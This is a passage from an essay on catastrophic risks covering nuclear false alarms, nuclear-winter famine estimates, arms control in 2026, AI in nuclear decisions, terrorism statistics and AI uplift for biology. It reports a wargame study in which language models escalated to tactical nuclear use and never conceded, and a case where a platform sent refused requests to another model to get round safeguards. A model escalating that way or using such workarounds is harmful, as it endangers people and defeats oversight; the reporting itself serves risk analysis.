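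Errors of this sort continued after the Cold War. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii pressed the wrong button and sent phones across the state a warning that a missile was on its way. The worker's agency took 38 minutes to send a correction by text, which is longer than a missile from Russia would need to reach the United States. The armed forces confirmed that they had detected nothing. Knight-Boyle asks what people would have assumed if the false alarm had come during a crisis with a nuclear rival.

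### Deterrence as a check

The obvious reply is that this leaves out the most important check, the enemy. A country that attacks a nuclear power can expect a nuclear attack in return, even after a heavy first strike, because some submarines will survive. Rival states are independent, watch each other closely and have enormous power over each other. The threat of retaliation also works before a launch, as any check on nuclear war must. No nuclear state has used nuclear weapons against another. If deterrence is the reason, nuclear war might be an unusual case of institutions preventing a disaster rather than an exception.

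Much of this is right, but deterrence works on leaders who are deciding whether to start a war. It does much less to restrain a leader who wrongly believes that one has already started. It may even make that mistake more dangerous, because each side keeps some missiles ready to launch within minutes, to show that it could retaliate before incoming missiles destroy its weapons. Critics of prompt launch told the Congressional Research Service that a president who had acted on one of the Cold War's false warnings would have started a global nuclear war. Defenders of the policy answer that the president can always wait, that nobody would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having the option either to launch promptly or to wait strengthens deterrence. The Service sets out both positions without choosing between them. Waiting is possible, but it would be hard for a president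 who expected to lose the land-based missiles in eight minutes.

Deterrence also does more harm than other checks when it fails, because retaliation would add to the destruction caused by the first nuclear attack. Police who fail to prevent a robbery do not respond with destruction on that scale.

The political scientist John Mueller thinks the whole nuclear danger is exaggerated. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he argues that the leaders who came out of the Second World War had plenty of reasons to avoid another one and would probably have done so without nuclear weapons. He adds that forecasts of dozens of countries soon having the bomb were wrong, and that terrorists would find it far harder to build or steal one than officials claim. Like Pinker, he blames nuclear fears for helping to justify the invasion of Iraq.

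Mueller's case and the case for deterrence are both reassuring, but they are hard to reconcile. If leaders would have kept the peace anyway, deterrence achieved little, and the world ran the risk of false alarms for almost no benefit. Mueller is most persuasive about wars that somebody chooses to start, and less so about the near misses, when a nuclear war might have begun even though nobody wanted one.

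### From fire to famine

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested from the National Academies in 2021, traces the harm from the explosion to the food supply. Heat from the detonation burns people and sets materials alight kilometres away. The blast wave knocks down buildings, puts out some fires and starts others. If there is enough to burn, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards.

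The effect of the soot depends heavily on how high it rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, the stable layer above most weather, it can stay for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the land. Rainfall would begin to change within about two weeks. Damage to the ozone layer would also let more ultraviolet light through, and harvests would shrink even in countries outside the war.

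The best-known estimate of the resulting famine comes from the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues, who published it in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. They simulated six wars that put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. A climate model gave the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, and further models turned these into harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and catches of fish. Xia and colleagues then worked out how many people each country could keep alive if international food trade stopped. Three of the six wars show the range:

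| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In each of these wars, hunger would kill nine to fifteen times as many people as the weapons. Most of the people who starved would be in countries that were not bombed. The estimate assumes that trade ends completely and that people adapt only in limited ways, so the toll would be lower if governments shared food or people ate more of the grain that now goes to animals.

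It also assumes that the soot gets there in the first place, and researchers disagree about this. The amount in the stratosphere is roughly the product of four numbers:

*S* = *A* × *F* × *k* × *h*

Here *A* is the area that burns, *F* is the weight of fuel burned per unit area, *k* is the fraction of the fuel that turns into soot, and *h* is the fraction of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction.

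In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a small war between India and Pakistan and found that very little of the soot rose high enough to last. Alan Robock, who worked on the famine study with Xia, and other researchers objected that the team had modelled a place with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too early. A team at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, reported in 2020 that the result depends heavily on how much flammable material a city contains, so the disagreement is partly about something that can be measured.

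The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute. It ran no models of its own, and its remit left out radioactive fallout. It counted fires and their smoke among the most uncertain steps from nuclear war to climate effects, because researchers know surprisingly little about how much material in modern cities could burn, and fires in older cities may be a poor guide. It also treated the removal of soot by rain as a major unknown. Ross (2025) covered the committee's work for the magazine *Arms Control Today* in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, under a headline that also described scientists as divided.

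The committee questioned the size of the wars that earlier researchers had imagined. Many had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than now exist, or that countries would fire everything they had, when about half is more likely. The committee's own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's war between the United States and Russia. That makes five billion deaths look like an estimate for an unusually bad war. But halving the size of a war wouldn't necessarily halve the harm, because once smoke has blocked most of the sunlight, adding more makes less difference. Xia's largest war between India and Pakistan, with only 500 weapons, would still starve 2.5 billion people if the soot estimates are right.

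### Why there would probably be survivors

Even so, most analysts think that a full nuclear war would leave many people alive. If 5.3 billion people starved and several hundred million more died in the attacks, more than two billion of today's eight billion would remain. Most targets are in the northern hemisphere. Australia and New Zealand would stay warmer than the countries that fought and grow more food than their people need. The soot would mostly clear within about a decade, and the war could kill everyone only if its effects reached every remote island and fishing village before then. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached a similar conclusion about an AI that deliberately set off the world's arsenals.

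The chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction is uncertain. The committee warned that models built for today's conditions may be inaccurate for sudden, severe cooling, and hardly anyone has modelled famine, fallout, epidemics and the loss of government together. These gaps are reasons to put the chance of extinction above zero, but few experts think it is high.

This is a problem for the sceptical claim that only nuclear war is existential. If "existential" means causing extinction, nuclear war probably doesn't qualify either, and nobody knows how likely it is that civilisation would collapse after one and never recover. The better reason for treating nuclear war as an exception is that it could escalate faster than institutions could stop it, then wreck the ones needed for repair. That reason is sound even if some people would survive. Someone who accepts it for nuclear weapons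 can't dismiss AI merely because nobody has shown how it would kill everyone.

### The nuclear position in 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 nuclear warheads worldwide at the start of 2025, down from a peak of around 70,000 in the 1980s. About 9,600 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. The United States has roughly 3,700 in its stockpile and China about 600, according to an essay in AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

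Most of the agreements behind that decline are gone. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. It expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, while the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

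There has been one encouraging sign. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) reported that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said the same in 1985, and later signed a treaty that destroyed a whole class of missiles. The statement alone does not limit any weapons or provide for inspections. Without treaty inspections, each side has to rely on satellites, spies and worst-case guesses about what the other is doing.

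The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight early in 2026, the closest it has ever been. In 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, it stood at 12 minutes. The setting is the opinion of a panel of experts who also consider climate change, biological threats and AI, so the change doesn't mean that nuclear war is now eight times as likely. It does show that people who follow the subject closely are worried, including about AI in nuclear decision-making.

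### How AI changes the danger

The AI Frontiers essay argues that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. It dismisses the film scenario in which a machine launches the missiles itself.

Nuclear deterrence can tolerate a large gap between rivals. China has deterred the United States for decades with far fewer warheads, and still has only about 16 percent as many. But leaders seem to see AI as a race in which the country that comes second loses everything and may never catch up. The nuclear danger would be greatest if a government believed that a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or disable its command network. It could then no longer count on retaliating, so waiting would start to look riskier than acting. Some strategists already want states to deter one another's AI projects.

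AI also makes it harder for governments to know what is going on. Inspectors can count ships and missiles, but nobody can measure how good a rival's software is. The essay compares the present with the years before 1914, when generals believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. That mistaken belief helped rush Europe into war. Forgery adds to the confusion, and leaders in the United States and Pakistan have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

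The essay's argument about speed is less convincing. It claims that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to steer, cut the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes down to less than ten. But the president may already have less than ten minutes, and the satellites would still see the heat of the rockets that launch these weapons. Knight-Boyle describes a more specific problem, which is that a glide weapon can change course. Officers would have about as much warning as before, but they might not know where the weapon would land.

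### Language models in a nuclear crisis

The most discussed evidence about AI advice is a King's College London study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

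On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them, with no numbers to show which was more extreme. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action had been changed knew it was unintended.

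The share of games in which each model reached each level was as follows:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95 percent of games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and posturing in which nobody fires anything. News coverage emphasised this figure, and the AI Frontiers essay wrongly repeats that the models reached for the nuclear trigger that often. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the simulated accidents, which pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

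The real results are still alarming. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minor one to surrender, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom worked as deterrents, since the opponent backed down after only a quarter of them.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the rules. In games without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of games. With a deadline, it used these weapons in every game and won three-quarters of its matches. Payne admits that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a real nuclear crisis has a deadline, and anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without one would have called it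 cautious.

These were games that a model could win without anyone dying. One of the two leaders was designed to take risks, and most matches ended in a knockout, which rewards aggression. No people played, so the results can't show whether human players would have held back under the same rules. Payne does cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may behave better or worse. Payne's study is best taken as a reason to test any model, including under time pressure, before a government relies on its advice in a crisis.

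### Would a government hand over the decision?

The AI Frontiers essay argues that no country will put AI in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Such a system would have to withstand every attempt by an enemy to feed it false data, and it would have no real nuclear wars to learn from. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Politicians also like power, so a president who would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice is very unlikely to let one start a nuclear war, and a dictator is even less likely to share control. Armed forces want AI for finding and striking moving targets, whereas most nuclear targets are large, fixed and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

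Most of this is persuasive, but the history of advance permission counts against the part about power. For decades, American presidents gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons because they feared an attack would leave no time to ask. That authority went to people rather than computers and came with strict conditions, but it shows that leaders who feared losing the ability to retaliate were willing to share the decision. Faster weapons would make that fear worse.

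Governments could also come to depend on AI without delegating any decisions to it. A model might sort the satellite data, summarise the intelligence, estimate what the enemy intends and rank the options before the president decides. The essay expresses confidence that leaders won't blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. With less than ten minutes to decide, though, a president's judgement would rest largely on what other people had just said, and some of them might be repeating the model's output. Petrov doubted his computer because he knew how unreliable it was, but an officer whose system had been right for ten years might not. Good software could also help, by recognising that a warning like Petrov's came from sunlight on clouds.

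The latest promises concern the decision to attack. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He said no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent used the words "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for any AI. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America found no mention of the agreement on military decisions in any written statement from the talks.

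This pledge is broader than what Biden and Xi agreed, because it covers all major military action, but it is also vaguer. Bessent's remarks did not mention nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A human could be "involved" by deliberating for hours or by approving a machine's recommendation with four minutes left to decide.

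## Terrorism

Terrorism most clearly supports the claim that institutions contain most of the harm people do. Terrorists killed 5,582 people worldwide in 2025, fewer than one in a million, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). Deaths fell by 28 percent in a year and incidents fell by 22 percent to 2,944, both the lowest totals since 2007. At the 2025 rate, terrorists would need more than 140,000 years to kill a tenth of humanity.

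Terrorism deaths in the West rose by 280 percent, to 57. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing* ranks Pakistan as the worst-affected country, a position Burkina Faso used to hold. Neither government fully controls its territory. This fits the sceptical argument, since terrorism seems to do most harm where police and courts are weakest.

### Why attacks stay small

Most terrorists do not want to kill everyone, because they usually want something from the survivors, such as a change of policy or a state of their own. Fish (2023), writing in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, calls it almost a tautology that terrorism has few victims, since terrorists attack a limited number of people to frighten millions.

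The few terrorists who do want mass death need skilled people to make a difficult weapon, but every new recruit might talk to the police or turn out to work for them. If each member had a 1 percent chance per year of giving the group away (an invented figure), a group of five would have a 95 percent chance of staying hidden for a year, and a group of 100 would have a 37 percent chance. Secrecy also makes the science worse, because people in hiding can't openly test their work or ask a stranger why it failed. Feltes (2021) notes that analysts traditionally consider nuclear and biological terrorism improbable because such weapons are hard to acquire.

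An ordinary bombing also meets all five conditions for a working check. Everyone notices it, and the damage ends with the explosion. The police are independent of the bombers and have the power to arrest them. Almost everyone survives, so societies can learn from an attack, as airlines did when they fitted stronger cockpit doors after 2001.

### Why averages mislead

Terrorists killed about two people per incident in 2025, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000. Attack sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning most attacks are small but a few are enormous. The average is therefore a worse guide to the extremes than it is for human height, where nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

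Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether an attack as large as that of 11 September was a freak event. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. One curve that fits the larger attacks is a power law:

Pr(*x*) ∝ *x*<sup>−α</sup>

Here *x* is the number of deaths and α is about 2.4 for attacks that kill at least ten people. With that value, frequency falls slowly as deaths rise, and attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. For attacks that crossed a national border, α was about 1.93. A power law with α below 2 has no finite average, so the average death toll would tend to keep rising as more attacks were recorded.

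Clauset and Woodard removed the 2001 attack from the data, drew thousands of random samples from the rest and fitted a curve to each sample. They then calculated the chance of at least one attack that killed 2,749 people or more, the toll they used for New York. Since several types of curve fitted the data about equally well, they reported them all:

| Curve | Chance of such an attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
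|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The range of 11 to 35 percent means the 2001 attack was not a statistical fluke, even though it killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest. The forecast for 2012 to 2021 was a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack on that scale if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, and a 4 to 12 percent chance if they fell to 400 a year.

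If the same power law, with α at 2.4, held for far larger attacks, one that killed 800 million people would be about 45 million times as rare as one the size of 11 September. But that figure is unreliable. The method assumes that the process behind the attacks stays the same, which other statisticians questioned, as Paddock (2013) records in *Editorial*. The data contain very few biological attacks. They also include only attacks that the police failed to stop, so they can't show what would happen if policing got worse.

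### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test case of a group with money and scientists that wanted a catastrophe. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes how the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the group had to bring on the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After failing to win election to the Japanese parliament, the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine to cause earthquakes.

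By the mid-1990s Aum had thousands of members, some of them trained scientists, and enough money to build its own plant for making the nerve agent sarin. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The attack was far smaller than the war Asahara wanted to start.

Aum Shinrikyo had money and members with degrees, but it failed mostly because its work was poor, evidently through inexperience. Its sarin was impure, its method of spreading it was crude, and it rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid. It had also tried several times to spread biological agents, causing no known deaths.

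The police were slow to act against Aum. Its members had murdered a lawyer and his family in 1989 and used sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, but the mass raids began only after the subway attack. Aum was free to keep trying for years, and its own incompetence protected the public better than the authorities did. A more skilful group might have done far more harm in the same time.

### Could terrorists end civilisation?

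In the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Kallenborn and Ackerman examine whether a more capable group could succeed. They define existential terrorism as action by a non-state group or individual that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, whether or not the attackers intend it.

A few beliefs could motivate someone to try to destroy humanity. Some cults think the world must be destroyed so a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet, and a person who cared only about ending suffering might conclude that nobody should be left to suffer. Among eight billion people, a handful will surely think this way. But a lone individual would struggle to cause a catastrophe, and persuading a group of capable people to help is much harder.

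Terrorists would threaten civilisation most directly by attacking with a weapon that could itself end it. Kallenborn and Ackerman think an engineered pathogen is the only existing weapon of this kind that terrorists could plausibly make and use on their own. They also consider superintelligence and self-copying nanorobots, neither of which existed when they wrote.

Terrorists could not plausibly acquire enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, but they might try to provoke a nuclear war between states by faking a missile warning, or by staging an attack and framing a rival power. A faked warning would be a deliberate version of the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983. Anyone ranking threats has to decide whether to count such a war under terrorism or nuclear war, because counting it under both would exaggerate the total risk.

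Sabotage would take less skill. If an asteroid were approaching, someone inside NASA could wreck the mission to deflect it, and someone at an AI company could remove the safeguards on a dangerous system. Ordinary attacks might also do unintended harm by distracting governments from graver dangers or provoking a destructive response. However, sabotage and ordinary attacks would ruin civilisation only if some other catastrophe were already close or if governments reacted very badly.

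Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists are very unlikely to end civilisation by any of these routes, at least for some years. They give no probability and describe their comparison of the routes as preliminary. Their conclusion seems right for the technology of 2023, but they add that advances such as AI could lower the barriers considerably.

### When the response does more harm

The writer John Robb argues in *Existential Risk?* that calling terrorism an existential threat after 2001 justified actions that did far more harm than terrorism itself. His examples are the invasion of Iraq and domestic security measures such as the Patriot Act.

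The death tolls support the part about war. The attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. The wars that followed in Afghanistan and Iraq killed several hundred thousand by most counts, including almost 7,000 American troops. Not all of these deaths can be attributed to terrorism. Iraq had no part in the attacks, and the United States chose to invade it despite opposition from many governments. No one can know how many attacks al-Qaeda would have carried out if the United States had left it alone in Afghanistan. Even so, it is hard to imagine the invasion of Iraq without the fear that the attacks created.

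This weakens the argument that terrorism shows institutions can contain damage. Police and intelligence agencies did limit further attacks, but other parts of the same government multiplied the harm. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn of a worse outcome, in which governments could respond to a major attack by monitoring everyone, and a would-be dictator could then take over the surveillance equipment. They mention the Reichstag fire of 1933, which the Nazis used to justify ending civil liberties in Germany.

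Robb applies the same argument to AI, and expects the companies that control it to use talk of extinction to justify keeping that control. It is reasonable to watch for this. But Robb dismisses AI on the grounds that it only simulates intelligence and so makes handy tools, and we can infer little from that about what such tools could help people do.

### Why a contagious disease would be different

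COVID-19 killed about as many people as terrorists would in 1,200 years at the 2025 rate, though probably nobody released it to cause harm. Unlike a bomb, a contagious pathogen multiplies after its release.

A contagious biological weapon would leave a check without two things it needs to work, time and power. If each infected person infects two others every five days, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round, after 50 days, and about a million in the twentieth, after 100. A long incubation period could also delay detection. Once the disease was spreading, catching the attacker would not stop the harm, and no government has power over outbreaks in other countries. Health agencies would still be independent of the attackers, and enough people would probably survive to learn from the outbreak. Whether a pathogen could kill everyone is a separate and much harder question.

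AI might give terrorists expertise without the extra recruits who make a conspiracy easy to discover. A group of five with a good AI adviser might be able to do work that used to take 50 people. Researchers have begun to measure *uplift*, the difference between what people can do with AI and what they can do without it.

### Does AI help beginners with dangerous biology?

The largest public laboratory trial found that language models gave novices little help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use leading language models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus, using a harmless virus. The models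 ran without their usual safety filters.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a moderate reduction to 2.6 times. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting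 attention.

AI helped much more with work on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The gap in accuracy is too large to dismiss, although the study had only 57 participants and they knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

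*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026, casts doubt on an obvious explanation for the difference between the two results. The explanation is that AI can teach facts but not tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that comes from practice. That would be comforting, because better models might make little difference. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the policy institute RAND, read the trial participants' conversations and notebooks. Many participants who seemed to have failed at the bench had gone wrong earlier, at a step that needed only a computer, where the models often gave bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that the simplest forms of misuse require only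 basic laboratory skills.

There is less evidence about the newest models. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped beginners plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the existing model Kimi K3 did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small, paper-only trial whose results were not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with a rival is a sensible way to measure how much risk one release adds, but if every company does this, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total risk keeps growing.

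Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they ask better questions and can spot bad answers. Lone attackers would still struggle with the physical work, but an organised group such as Aum Shinrikyo could pool its skills and equipment. The review also notes that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory tests to confirm that it works.

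### The safeguards so far

AI companies have responded mainly by making their models refuse dangerous requests and by adding separate filters. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) lists stricter rules for sensitive topics at OpenAI, formal danger thresholds at Google DeepMind, and real-time filtering at Anthropic. Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98 percent of requests about biological weapons. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, someone who tried 35 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and repeated attempts may expose the person, so the company's monitoring matters as much as the refusals.

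Anthropic has become less confident that its models cannot help people make chemical or biological weapons. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help make known weapons of this kind, but not new ones, and applied stronger protections to match. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's 2025 models clearly could not give a skilled user meaningful help, but that the company can no longer say this of its current ones. Anthropic therefore released Claude Fable 5 with limits on a wide range of biology questions, including some from legitimate researchers, and kept the same limits for Fable 5.1. Outside reviewers, in *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, asked the company to run more human trials and let third parties assess the risk independently.

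The September report also shows how people get round one company's rules. Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Some of the work aimed to make a virus more transmissible. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

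A company has even less control over software that anyone can download. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of specialised biological AI tools in which 61.5 percent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Developers can leave data on dangerous viruses out of a model's training, but researchers have already restored some of the missing ability in one such model by training it further. Attackers who use these tools still have to turn a design into physical material, so Chan and colleagues consider the companies that make DNA to order a critical point of control. They can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but many screening systems look for similarity to known threats, and AI can now design working sequences that lack that similarity.

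## Political upheaval and state failure

Political violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026). That is about 44 times the toll from terrorism, but at this rate political violence would take more than 3,000 years to kill a tenth of humanity. If political instability threatens civilisation, it probably does so by damaging institutions.

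### Coups, civil wars, democratic decline and collapse

"Political instability" can mean at least four things, which affect institutions differently. A *coup* replaces the people at the top and may leave the rest of the state working. Powell and Thyne, who keep a worldwide list, define it as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove the head of government. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By December 2025, Africa had seen 11 successful military takeovers since 2020, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*. Late that year, soldiers ousted the presidents of Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, while an attempt in Benin failed within a day. UNDP (2026), the UN's development agency, examined these three cases and called for more credible government and better public services, which suggests that coups often result from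 institutions that were already failing.

In a *civil war*, the government loses control of part of its territory. Uppsala researchers recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since their records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023, and in the rest governments fought rebels at home, according to WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people. In Sudan, paramilitary fighters massacred civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher. The fighting between India and Pakistan killed far fewer people but was arguably more dangerous for the rest of the world because both countries have nuclear weapons.

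*Democratic decline* can remove the limits on whoever runs a state without weakening the state itself. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. They work with V-Dem, a project that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to score countries. They found 44 countries becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 becoming more democratic, down from 27.

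The size of the decline depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, the average score for liberal democracy has fallen by 10 percent since 2012, to its 1995 level. Weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 percent since 2003, to its 1978 level. Many countries are close to the line between democracy and autocracy, so the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. Our World in Data (2022), in an article updated in April 2026, compares the leading measures and concludes that the decline is real and substantial, but also "uncertain and limited". According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, observes that countries are becoming autocratic more slowly than in the twentieth century and usually with less violence.

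Which checks have weakened matters more here than the number of democracies. Over ten years, freedom of expression worsened in 44 countries and improved in 11, which makes problems harder to notice. Legislatures became less able to restrain the executive in 21 countries and more able in four, so problems are also harder to stop. In the United States, the score for legislative constraints fell by a third in 2025 alone, to its lowest level in over a century, while election scores held steady.

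The *collapse of a state* is the failure of its central government. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies extreme risks, distinguishes it from *societal collapse*, in which government, the economy and the population all decline together, quickly and lastingly. Somalia lost its central government in 1991. Kemp reports in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that a decade later deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30 percent and infant mortality by 24 percent, and that Somalis' lives had improved on most measures, even compared with their neighbours'. School enrolment and adult literacy got worse. Kemp is comparing Somalia with how it was under a brutal dictatorship, and his comparison skips the famine of the early 1990s, which by some estimates killed hundreds of thousands of people. Still, Somalia is good evidence that people can survive without a central government, at least when functioning countries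 around them can trade with them and send aid.

### Why past collapses did not end civilisation

Kemp assembled a dataset of more than 300 states from the past 5,000 years. They lasted 326 years on average, but the largest empires, covering more than a million square kilometres, lasted only 155. Every state before the present ones has ended, but most ended without a societal collapse.

Even the collapses were regional. When the western Roman Empire fell, the population of Rome shrank from about a million to 30,000. Someone born in Roman Britain in 360 could have seen coins, baths and market towns disappear within their lifetime, while an aristocrat in southern France might have noticed little change except in who collected the taxes. The eastern half of the empire lasted for another thousand years. About 90 percent of the empire's people had been farmers, who could still grow food without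 the imperial government.

Neighbours also preserved knowledge that a collapsed society had lost. In about 1200 BCE, a network of kingdoms and empires around the eastern Mediterranean broke down within a century. The Greeks stopped writing for roughly 400 years, then learned again by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from what is now the Lebanese coast. The collapse had no noticeable effect on civilisations in China. In North America, people abandoned the city of Cahokia so completely that local tradition has no stories about it, but much of the culture it had pioneered survived elsewhere for centuries.

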